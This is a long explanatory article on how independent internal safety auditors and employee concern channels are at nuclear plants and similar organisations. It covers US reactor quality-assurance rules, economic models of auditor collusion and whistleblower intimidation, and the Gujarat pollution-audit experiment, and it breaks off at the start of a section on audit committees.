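# Independence of internal safety audit and employee concern channels in high-hazard organisations

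## What internal safety audit and employee concern channels are

High-hazard organisations are those in which a mistake in ordinary work can kill people or cause irreversible damage. They include nuclear power stations, aircraft makers, chemical plants and space agencies and, on some accounts, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Nearly all of them employ people to check whether the organisation has done its safety work and whether that work is adequate. This checking is called internal safety audit, and at nuclear plants the quality assurance department does most of it. Many high-hazard organisations also have a concern channel, which is any internal route for employees to report a danger other than through their own supervisor. In the nuclear industry, a channel with dedicated staff who receive and investigate reports is called an employee concerns programme.

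Internal safety auditors and the staff who handle employee concerns are paid by the organisation their findings may embarrass. Often they also report to the line managers whose work they are supposed to question, and who are responsible for delivering output on budget and on schedule. Regulators, engineers and accountants have argued for decades about how credible these checkers can be, and about what happens when a reorganisation moves them to a different manager.

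### One weld, two people who know about it

In a hypothetical example, a nuclear plant is near the end of a refuelling shutdown, and its owner has already announced a restart date. A maintenance crew has replaced a length of pipe in a system that would cool the reactor after an accident, and a quality assurance auditor checks the paperwork for one of the new welds. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US quality assurance rule for reactors, allows only qualified people using qualified procedures to do such welding. The inspection record must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and any action taken on a deficiency. The record for this weld names an inspector and reports a pass, but according to the gate log, that inspector was off site for the whole day of the inspection.

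The weld may be sound, but the record doesn't show whether it is, and finding out means a fresh examination, possibly cutting the weld out, and a later restart. The auditor writes a finding. Appendix B then requires the plant to correct the problem promptly and, if it is significant, to establish the cause and report it to the appropriate levels of management. The managers responsible for the audited area must also review the audit results. They need the results because they have to fix the weld, but they are also the people with the most to lose from a delay, and they are among the first to read the finding. They will have views on whether the inspection was missed or only recorded incorrectly.

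A technician on the crew knows something that no record contains. The supervisor told everyone to sign the forms first and let the inspections catch up, and this weld was not the only one. The technician has already raised it with the supervisor, who said the matter was in hand. For someone in that position, US plants generally offer what Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues (1994), in *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation*, call internal "safety nets": an open door to a higher manager, a report to quality assurance, or some form of employee concerns programme. (James Lieberman led a review team of officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, the federal regulator; an "alleger" is the NRC's word for a person who reports a concern.)

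Suppose the technician picks the concerns programme. The investigator may keep the technician's name out of the file as far as possible, look into the welds and report back. But if the investigator forwards the report to the maintenance manager for comment, the manager, who has a crew of six, can quickly guess who wrote it. The technician may then get a worse shift pattern or a poor appraisal. If this happens because of the report, it is retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for raising a concern. The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" for a workplace where staff hesitate to speak up because they fear retaliation.

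Internal safety audits and employee concern channels fail in different ways. An auditor can lose access to important records or have a finding softened before it reaches senior management, but both leave some trace. A concern channel fails when people stop using it, which is harder to detect because a plant with no problems would also have no concerns on file.

### Reporting lines and the three lines model

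A reporting line is the chain of managers who appoint, pay, appraise and can remove a person or team. Auditors often have two reporting lines, one functional and one administrative. The functional superior approves the audit plan and budget, receives the results, and decides on the head auditor's appointment, pay and removal. The administrative superior handles routine matters such as leave, expenses and office space. For example, a head of audit might report functionally to a board committee and administratively to the chief executive.

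This arrangement works as long as the administrative superior handles only administration, but that limit is easily crossed. Even a manager who only approves travel can stop a site visit, and whoever writes the annual appraisal has considerable functional control, even if the organisation chart shows the reporting line as administrative.

Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, internal audit reports functionally to the board. The Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, have the head of internal audit rely on the board for the function's mandate and resources. At least once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the function is organisationally independent and disclose anything that has impaired its independence. These are professional standards that no nuclear regulator enforces, and most people who follow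 them audit accounts and business processes rather than technical work such as welds.

The institute also publishes the three lines model, which it last revised in 2020. Line management is responsible for managing risk, specialist functions such as compliance or risk management advise and challenge it, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. Several writers on AI governance have used the model in their own proposals. Nuclear practice fits the model only roughly. A quality assurance department carries out audits, which is third-line work, but commonly answers to an executive, as a second-line function does. An employee concerns programme has no obvious place in the model, since it may receive complaints about any of the three lines.

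### Five tests of independence

Job titles and department names are a poor guide to independence, since a department of "independent oversight" can sit almost anywhere in an organisation. Five questions about any auditor or concerns investigator are more useful.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who controls their career. If an audit finding delays the maintenance manager's restart date, and that manager also appraises the auditor, the auditor's next promotion depends on the person whose work they have just delayed.

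It matters who sees the unedited findings of internal safety audits and employee concern channels, because editing can turn "The inspector was not on site" into "documentation discrepancies" before it reaches the head of the plant, without anyone lying.

The independence of these channels partly depends on who sets their scope and access. Limits on scope can look harmless, but Lieberman and colleagues worried that some companies had restricted their channels to "safety-related" matters in the technical sense of Appendix B, so that an employee with a concern about site security or radiation practices might never report it.

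Who can close or publish a finding? When someone overrules the checker, must they give a written reason, and is there a route of appeal?

The table shows how the tests apply to four places where an organisation might put a checker. The entries describe the usual case, and particular contracts, charters and statutes can change any of them.

| Test | Under the head of the unit checked | Under a superior shared with that unit | Under the board | Outside the organisation |
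|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Unit head | Shared superior, who also answers for output | Board or its audit committee | Own employer, who may want the next contract |
| Unedited findings | Unit head, then whoever the unit head chooses | Shared superior | Board | The assessor, then whoever the contract or statute names |
| Scope and access | Unit head | Shared superior | Board sets scope; staff still control daily access | Contract, or law in the case of a regulator |
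| Closing or publishing | Unit head | Shared superior settles disputes | Board can keep a finding open; publication is rare | Assessor can keep it open; publication depends on terms |
| When overruled | Silence, or going over the boss's head | Appeal ends with the shared superior | Disagreement reaches the directors | Resignation or disclosure; a regulator can issue orders |

The second column covers a wide range of cases. A shared superior who runs a single site and has promised a restart date is in nearly the same position as the unit head, while a chief executive with twenty sites can more easily accept losing a week at one of them. The last column covers external assessors, which are people or bodies outside the organisation with access to check its safety work. It combines regulators, who can compel access, with consultants, who have only the access the client agreed to.

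The best survey of employee concerns programmes in the nuclear record comes from Lieberman and colleagues, who had NRC inspectors ask a standard set of questions at 72 power plant sites and 12 fuel facilities. Nine of the plant sites and two of the fuel facilities had no programme. Inspectors reported about three-quarters of the existing programmes as independent of line management, and around a third of those brought in outside consultants at least occasionally.

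Public comments that the same team collected suggest that the three-quarters figure overstates the programmes' independence. Commenters wrote that some programmes received concerns independently but automatically passed the follow-up to line management, and that others let line management judge which concerns deserved priority. A number of commenters thought the programmes existed only to tell managers who had raised concerns. The commenters were not a random sample, and the team observed that most of the employees who wrote in had had bad experiences or held a poor opinion of the programmes. Still, the distinction between independent intake and independent investigation holds regardless of how many people complained, and an inspector who looks only at the organisation chart will miss it.

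### What US reactor rules ask of quality assurance

Criterion I of Appendix B, which dates from 1970, governs internal safety audit at American reactors. The company that holds or seeks the licence may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it. It must define in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety functions, both those who do the work and those who check it. The checkers must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management high enough to secure that freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

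Because plants differ in staffing, activities and locations, Criterion I allows the organisational structure to "take various forms", provided that those performing quality assurance have the required authority and freedom. Whatever the structure, the person responsible for quality assurance at any location must have direct access to the levels of management needed to do the job.

Criterion I only partly meets the five tests. It covers access to senior managers fairly well and explicitly mentions cost and schedule pressure. It doesn't specify who appraises, pays or dismisses the checker, give the checker a right to publish, or set a procedure for when management overrules the checker. What it requires depends mostly on the word "sufficient". Read literally, it allows a quality assurance manager to report to a site executive who also runs production, if the company can show that the manager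 is free in practice, which is hard to do before anything has gone wrong.

Elsewhere, Appendix B requires different degrees of independence for different tasks. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, but that person may come from the same organisation. An inspector may belong to the organisation that does the work but must not have performed the activity being inspected. Only auditors must have no direct responsibilities in the area they check. In the weld example, the inspector who should have looked at the pipe could therefore lawfully have worked for the maintenance department, but the auditor who noticed the gap could not have had direct responsibility for that work. The rule combines embedding (placing checkers inside the unit they check or under the same manager) with separation (placing them outside that unit's reporting line).

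In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, as part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a very large rewrite of its reactor rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the close of public comment, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the final rule at 26 February 2027.

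Appendix T has eleven criteria, compared with eighteen in Appendix B. Under Criterion 1, the applicant would define its own organisational structure and levels of authority. Managers would assess their own quality programme under Criterion 10, and under Criterion 11 the company would arrange an independent assessment by technically qualified people with "sufficient authority and freedom from their management". The NRC also wants companies using Appendix T to get its approval before they change the documented quality system, so they would presumably need approval before any reorganisation that changed the checkers' documented position.

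A plant could use Appendix T only if it repeats an earlier plant with no change to its safety equipment and the company has procedures for putting the appendix into effect, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee judged Appendix T an adequate substitute for Appendix B at such plants and suggested that the NRC consider opening it to first-of-a-kind designs too. NRC staff had told the committee that Appendix T supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B. Only inspections can show whether "freedom from their management" will mean more in practice than "sufficient independence" has meant.

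### What the rules ask of concern channels

Federal regulations require US reactor owners to have quality assurance but not an employee concerns programme. Section 50.7 of the same regulations bans retaliation, and the NRC has preferred to supplement that ban with advice.

The preference goes back to the 1994 review, in which Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the NRC had not done enough within its authority to create conditions in which employees felt free to raise concerns. Employees who suffered retaliation faced long and expensive litigation before any remedy, and the team doubted that people who understood this would risk speaking up. It nonetheless advised against making concerns programmes compulsory. It thought inspection and enforcement could not easily secure the features that matter most, such as independence, management support and credibility. A mandated programme under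 hostile managers would exist largely on paper. The team wanted every major licensee to have a safety net suited to its own structure, and asked the Commission to state this as an expectation.

In May 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear employees to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It defined a safety-conscious work environment as one where employees feel free to raise concerns both with their own management and with the NRC. The Commission mentioned a channel outside the normal management structure as one possible method, but accepted that it might not be practical for every employer.

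The NRC came close to adopting a firmer version soon afterwards. In February 1997 it asked for comments on standard remedies for companies that failed to maintain such an environment, including an order to set up a formal concerns programme where none existed. Callan (1997), in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*, recorded 31 responses. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, opposed the plan. So did the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, which thought the 1996 statement sufficient if the NRC enforced its existing regulations rigorously and consistently. Only a local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers backed the proposal as it stood, arguing that current regulations were inadequate. Callan, then the NRC's senior staff official, recommended withdrawing the plan and relying on case-by-case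 orders, fines and letters to companies about chilling effects.

The NRC's 2005 guidance took the same approach. In its draft, the NRC acknowledged that no regulation requires a safety-conscious work environment but said that it expects one. Under the draft, employees should be able to reach the concerns programme by walking in, telephoning or using a drop box, and they should be able to visit its office discreetly. The people who evaluate concerns should be independent of the line organisations involved and, for best effect, directly accountable to senior management. This arrangement corresponds to the shared-superior column of the table, with the shared superior at a senior level.

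The draft also addresses how to interpret a channel that receives few or no concerns. Managers could compare the number of concerns employees take to the NRC with the number they raise internally, and track the share of anonymous reports, since employees who trust the internal channel should have less need for the regulator or anonymity. The NRC warned that no single indicator is enough. In a passage on contractors, it said that a safety-conscious environment is under most strain when employment conditions change, and advised licensees to review such changes beforehand. The Tennessee Valley Authority faced a harder case when it restructured its own concerns programme, because the change affected the concerns staff themselves.

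### Four positions on where the checkers belong

People who think separation is necessary argue from incentives. An auditor who questions the weld record makes trouble for somebody, and if that person decides the auditor's pay, the auditor will eventually learn which findings are worth writing up, even if no one gives an improper order. Most of the commenters Lieberman and colleagues heard from on the subject thought independence was critical to a programme's credibility. They meant that the programme should report to a senior corporate official and use technical experts from outside line management. If the incentive argument is right, a checker moved under the unit it checks should report fewer or less blunt findings, even under decent managers. Advocates of separation do not always consider that a more distant checker also hears less.

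Advocates of embedding inspectors in work crews argue that a defect costs least to fix on the day it happens. An inspector who works beside the welders can see that an examination was missed before the crew closes up the pipe, while an auditor from head office finds it in a file weeks later, if the sample happens to include it. Appendix B gives this view some support by providing for hold points, stages beyond which work may not proceed without the consent of a designated representative, who has to be present and know the job well. Supporters add that colleagues will tell someone they know things they would never put in a formal report. However, the representative at a hold point must be willing to withhold consent while the whole crew waits, and an embedded inspector has to refuse people who can make the job unpleasant for the rest of the year. The case for embedding is therefore strongest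 for honest mistakes that everyone would like to catch, and weakest where the supervisor already knows about the problem.

A third group thinks the argument about organisation charts is misplaced. An NRC study that Congress requested in the 1980s traced the major quality failures in reactor construction to utility managements that could not or did not control their projects effectively, partly because some project teams had never built a nuclear plant. Better placement of the auditors would not have supplied that experience. Lieberman and colleagues found that a concerns programme's success depended mainly on what employees believed about it, and that careful procedures and ample resources achieve little if staff are convinced that management is secretly unsupportive. They even allowed that a site with a good atmosphere and little history of harassment might need no formal programme. If this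 group is right, the same chart will work at one plant and fail at another, which the histories of Millstone, Davis-Besse, Hanford and Palisades help to test. The weakness of this view is that employees' beliefs about a programme depend partly on its reporting line. The same review reported that credibility fell sharply when employees thought line management controlled the programme's staff.

The last group thinks no internal arrangement is enough, because every internal reporting line ends with someone who wants the plant to run. Some commenters in 1993 asked for direct NRC participation in each concerns programme, or for an "independent safety advocate" at every site, licensed by the NRC and answerable to it. Others would accept an external assessor with guaranteed access and freedom to publish. An outsider passes the career test more clearly than any employee can, at least when the organisation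 is not paying them. But outsiders can have their own loyalties and habits. The same commenters complained of cosy relationships between NRC staff and plant managers, and of inspectors who questioned the alleger's credibility instead of resolving the technical concern. An outside body also sees the plant only through visits and samples. To learn about the weld record, it would depend on an auditor who had kept the finding intact or a technician willing to talk.

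## What economic models say about a checker who depends on the checked

Economic models support both sides of the disagreement about where checkers belong. Models in which a supervisor can trade favours with the people under inspection mostly support separating the two. Models in which superiors know less than their subordinates mostly support leaving decisions with people close to the work. Although none of these models describes a nuclear plant, they are useful because the modeller has to state what each person wants, knows and can offer the others, so a reader can see which assumption a conclusion rests on.

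### The owner, the supervisor and the worker

The first family of models starts with Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year. It describes an organisation with three levels. A worker makes pieces that may be good or faulty, and the owner sees only that they have arrived. Between them, a supervisor, who is a production engineer in Tirole's example, takes a sample, counts the faulty pieces and sends the owner a report that may be dishonest.

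If the owner can see every payment among the three, a flat salary is enough to keep the engineer honest. The engineer earns the same whatever the report contains, and so has no reason to lie. The owner can then cut the worker's pay when the sample is bad, which gives the worker a reason to take care. For one salary, the owner learns as much as by taking the sample in person.

If the worker and the engineer can trade favours that the owner cannot see, even a small favour is enough to keep the engineer quiet. A bad report costs the worker money, while an engineer on a flat salary loses nothing by leaving out a few faulty pieces. Tying the engineer's pay to the report does not help. The two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and share it, so the report carries no information about the pieces. Tirole concluded that in this extreme case the owner would not hire a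 supervisor at all. He got the same result without secrecy when the owner signs with a contractor first and lets the contractor settle terms with a subcontractor afterwards.

The extreme case depends on the owner having no other evidence of quality. If the owner has even an imperfect sign of quality, they can give the supervisor a reason to be strict by tying the supervisor's pay to it. This is harder in high-hazard work because the sign may come very late, as when a weld that nobody inspected holds for decades.

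The supervisor also becomes useful again if evidence can be hidden but not invented, which is the usual assumption in later work. The owner can then pay the supervisor more for a report than the worker would offer for silence. A worker who would lose L because of a report will give up as much as L to prevent it. Favours are usually worth less to the supervisor than to the worker (an hour of the worker's time may be worth only half an hour to the supervisor), so the supervisor receives some fraction k of what the worker gives up. To keep reports honest, the owner must pay at least k × L for each one. The flat salary, which was the best contract when everyone could see everything, now leaves the supervisor most open to favours.

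In these terms, separating auditors from the managers they audit is a way to make k small. A maintenance manager who appraises the auditor can offer a promotion or a better post while giving up almost nothing, and the offer looks like ordinary management. The manager has much less to offer an auditor who works for someone else. Tirole expected hidden favours to be mostly non-monetary. As evidence of such coalitions, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Parisian accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found in the 1960s that foremen there usually sided with their employees, and that their superiors struggled to get information from them.

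Tirole also argued that long relationships make coalitions easier to enforce, since each side can return a favour later. He thought this helped explain why organisations use consulting firms and some governments rotate civil servants between posts. Many checkers already have connections to the people they will check before they start. Mookherjee and colleagues (2020) gave the examples of company directors with chief executives and regulators with private utilities, and noted that little research on hierarchical contracts had examined such connections.

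Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who, before inspecting anything, accepts a favour in return for not looking. An auditor who never compares the inspection record with the gate log has no finding to suppress, and so leaves less of a trace than one who buries a finding. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore this form of collusion if looking costs little and is likely to turn something up.

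Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, showed that if corrupt auditors can conceal evidence but not forge it, the frequency of audits makes no difference to the owner. If they can forge it, the owner gains from both more frequent and more accurate observations. The second case applies to a plant where inspectors sign for examinations that never took place.

### Occasional outside audits

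*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use audit reports to write a contract with a manager who knows more about the business than they do. The internal auditor costs nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may use the internal auditor every time and the external auditor at random. Occasional external audits can be enough because an internal auditor who hides something cannot know whether the external auditor will check.

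Auditors are worth having in this model only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But Kofman and Lawarree found that heavier punishment also makes collusion more expensive to prevent, because the manager will offer the auditor a larger bribe. Even with unlimited punishments and free auditing, the owners would stop short of maximum deterrence.

The assumption that outsiders never collude is strong, especially for paid consultants. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers an owner who has no trustworthy supervisor and instead hires a second untrustworthy one. The owner sets the rewards so that each supervisor does better by telling the truth if the other might, which makes it hard for them to stay silent together. The method is less promising when both supervisors answer to the same unit head, who can make one offer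 to both.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has found a defect. Reporting it is worth 1 to the auditor, in professional satisfaction and the good opinion of senior people. The head of the unit can offer the auditor career benefits worth 4 for staying silent. If the auditor conceals the defect, there is a probability p that the concealment later comes to light, in which case the auditor loses 20.

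For an embedded auditor, silence is worth 4 − 20p, where p is the chance of exposure, and reporting is worth 1. The auditor therefore stays silent when p is below 0.15. A separated auditor works for someone else, and the unit head can offer only 0.5 for silence. This auditor always reports, because 0.5 is less than the value of reporting even when there is no chance of exposure.

Separation looks clearly better on these figures, but the auditor has to find the defect first. Suppose a separated auditor finds it with probability 0.4, and an embedded auditor, who knows the crew and sees the work daily, finds it with probability 0.7.

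| Chance of exposure (p) | Value of silence to the embedded auditor | Value of reporting | Chance that a defect is found and reported: embedded | Chance that a defect is found and reported: separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.1 embedding yields no reports, and at p = 0.2 it yields nearly twice as many as separation. The auditor's character and skill are the same in both rows, so the change in the outside check determines which arrangement is better. To keep the embedded auditor honest, an external assessor who always spots concealment would need to examine slightly more than 15% of cases at random, and one who spots it half the time would need to examine slightly more than 30%.

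These numbers also illustrate the warning about heavy punishment. Suppose the company doubles the penalty on unit heads for defects to make them more careful, and the unit head responds by doubling the offer to 8. The embedded auditor now reports only if p is above 0.35. Since p is still 0.2, reports fall from 0.7 to zero.

Many auditors may report the defect whatever anyone offers them. If a share h of embedded auditors are like that, then at p = 0.1 embedding yields 0.7 × h, and it beats separation once h is above four-sevenths, or about 57%. But the company can't tell which auditors these are. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) studied an owner in this position in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. To deter collusion, the owner has to reward every auditor for refusing a bribe, including those who would have refused anyway. In the illustration at p = 0.1, that means raising the value of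 reporting from 1 to at least 2 for all of them. If the owner tolerates some collusion instead, the dishonest auditors make the audit less of a deterrent to managers.

### Models that favour closeness

The detection rates of 0.4 and 0.7 were assumptions, but a second group of models gives reasons to expect some gap between the two. In these models, authority also affects how hard people look.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions), which depends on who has the information. A director who has the right to stop a plant from restarting but knows nothing about the condition of its pipes will do what the best-informed person recommends. Similarly, an audit department may report to the board and have every formal power, but if it learns about the pipe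 welds only from the maintenance unit, that unit has the real authority.

Aghion and Tirole's model also links authority to effort. Suppose a superior learns enough to decide alone with probability E. The subordinate's findings then decide the outcome only in the remaining 1 − E of cases, and the subordinate's reason to investigate shrinks in proportion. More real authority for the subordinate encourages initiative, but the superior loses some control. They listed overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and having more than one superior among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. The last suggests that an auditor with separate functional and administrative superiors may have more real authority than the organisation chart implies, at least if the two do not coordinate.

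*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) makes the case for delegation most clearly. A superior can either ask a better-informed subordinate for advice and then decide, or hand over the decision. Delegation is better unless their aims conflict too much relative to the superior's uncertainty.

A standard textbook version of the problem shows why. The right amount of extra inspection is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the maintenance manager knows the figure, and the manager always wants somewhat less. The loss is the square of the gap between the amount chosen and the right amount. If the manager wants 0.1 too little and makes the decision, the loss is 0.01. If head office decides after asking the manager for advice, the manager understates the figure, head office allows for this, and only a crude message such as "a little" or "a lot" remains believable.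 The average loss is then about 0.031, roughly three times as high. But if the manager wants 0.3 too little, letting the manager decide gives a loss of 0.09, and head office does slightly better by ignoring the manager and always choosing 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.083.

Dessein also found that head office should sometimes delegate to an intermediary whose aims lie between its own and the manager's, because the manager will answer the intermediary more frankly. A quality manager placed inside the unit might fit that description. A right of veto usually makes head office worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Alonso (2009) found another reason to work closely together. Sharing control improves communication when the two parties' activities complement each other, but worsens it when one activity can substitute for the other. Planning a repair and planning its inspection look like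 complements, while two departments that could each do the same check look more like substitutes.

These results apply less well to safety audit as the conflict of interest grows. They fit a disagreement about how many welds to sample, where everybody wants a sound pipe and the manager is a little more impatient than the board, but they fit badly where a supervisor has told the crew to sign first and inspect later. That supervisor doesn't want the information to exist, which is close to the extreme conflict in which Dessein's argument for delegation fails and a veto becomes worth keeping.

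### Reports that a manager can punish

In the worked illustration, p was a given number, but at a real plant it depends partly on people like the technician, who know about the concealment and might tell someone. The unit head can influence them too, usually with threats.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a superior who wants to act on messages from a potential whistleblower, when the person accused can threaten to retaliate if the superior intervenes. If the superior investigates only when a report arrives, every investigation reveals to the accused that somebody talked. If the threat keeps the whistleblower quiet, no investigation follows and the accused never has to carry it out. Their earlier draft, *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), used the term "silent corruption" for the result, in which wrongdoing continues and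 nobody reports it.

Their remedy is to make an investigation weaker evidence that someone reported. Suppose the technician files a report in one month out of ten. If the concerns office investigates only when it receives a report, and investigates every one, an investigation proves that the technician reported. If it also investigates in a fifth of the months without a report, investigations take place in 28% of all months, and only about 36% of them follow a report. A manager who has promised to punish the technician after any investigation must now either punish someone who often said nothing or fail to carry out the threat.

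Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, offered a rule of thumb for introducing such a policy: first get people to complain, then increase enforcement without making an investigation a stronger sign that someone has complained. An office could begin by investigating a quarter of reports and 5% of months without a report, then move to all reports and 20% of months without one. At both stages, a report makes an investigation five times as likely. The first stage would be hard to defend at a nuclear plant, because three in four reports of possibly dangerous equipment would go uninvestigated. Routine investigations not prompted by a report are easier to justify there, and the plant can carry them out from the start.

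Harsher penalties for the wrongdoer are not a safe substitute. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a superior who may abuse several subordinates, none of whom can prove it. When the punishment is large relative to the gain, a superior who has abused one person becomes more reluctant to risk abusing another. A victim therefore has reason to think that the others have nothing to report, and holds back because victims are more willing to report if others will too. Reports become a poor guide to what happened, and abuse stays common. Pei and Strulovici suggest lower punishment as one remedy. The argument applies less well to a practice such as signing forms early, which a whole crew sees, so each member can expect the others to know about it.

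### Reading a falling number of concerns

If fear affects who reports, the number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose a plant has 50 safety problems in a year and staff report 80% of them, so the concerns programme receives 40 reports. The next year, after a reorganisation, it receives 10.

A fall to 10 reports may mean that the plant has become much safer. If staff still report 80% of problems, there are now 12.5 problems, of which 2.5 go unreported. But the programme would also receive 10 reports if there were still 50 problems and staff now reported only 20% of them, leaving 40 unreported. The number of reports depends on both the number of problems and the share that staff report, and the programme can observe only the number of reports. A rise is ambiguous for the same reason, and a manager who takes it as bad news may be penalising the channel when staff are simply reporting a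 larger share of problems.

The total number of concerns reported can also stay steady while the serious ones disappear. The collusion models imply that a unit head will pay or threaten most where a report would harm the unit most. For example, concerns about lighting and parking may keep arriving at the usual rate after concerns about welds have stopped.

In draft guidance, the NRC suggested comparing the number of concerns raised internally with the number taken to the regulator. That comparison misleads if employees fear that managers will identify them either way, because both numbers then fall, just as they would at a plant with fewer problems. A change in how well employees are protected is more informative. If a plant moves intake to an outside body in a month when nothing else changes, and reports triple, employees probably already had the extra concerns. Chassang and Padró i Miquel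 proved that unverifiable reports alone can be used to put bounds on the amount of wrongdoing, even when some of the people reporting have motives of their own.

The models can show that embedding works if the outside check is strong enough and that delegation works if the conflict of aims is small enough, but they cannot show whether a real plant meets these conditions. The values 4, 0.5 and 20 do not come from theory, and changing any of them moves the threshold. Experiments with auditors and with protected reporting have tested the direction of some of these effects and, in artificial settings, their size. Tirole took each person's access to information as fixed and explicitly left aside reorganisations that would change it. A company that moves its auditors changes both what they can see and who can reward them, and the net effect depends on which change is larger.

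## Experiments on auditors' incentives and protected reporting

In the economic models, auditors report honestly when the people they check have little to offer them and someone else may recheck the evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, created both conditions at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured the effect. The auditors worked for outside firms and checked pollution rather than safety. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who wanted to be rehired the next year had to keep the factory happy.

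### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. An audit team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to practise. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

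Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each of two regions to new rules for two years. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 233 remained under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed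 the same.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for suspended particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

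In repeat measurements at the old-rules plants, about 56% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the auditors had reported about 84%. The difference, 29 percentage points, is an estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance. The new rules cut this rate by 23 points, or 81%, to about 5%. For particulates, the auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did (39% against 14%).

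Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain much of this. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When the researchers also subtracted the repeat measurements, to allow for real differences in pollution, the effect within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

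About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, was about 200 milligrams per litre at plants whose effluent got no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

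Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and so little reason to pollute less. Internal safety audits will likewise change little if nobody acts on the findings, however independent the auditor's reporting line.

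Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could offset a higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work if they were not assigned at random. A company that only moves its auditors to a new manager has adopted roughly one part of the Gujarat package, so it cannot use the 81% figure to predict its own results.

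Employed auditors should be harder to corrupt than Gujarat's contractors in one respect, because a maintenance manager can't replace the plant's auditor every year with a cheaper and more obliging one. But they could also be easier to corrupt, because they may work with the same manager for twenty years and their reports don't necessarily go to an outside regulator.

Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300. Their measurements covered only two years, and they warn that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors too.

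### Internal auditors and the audit committee

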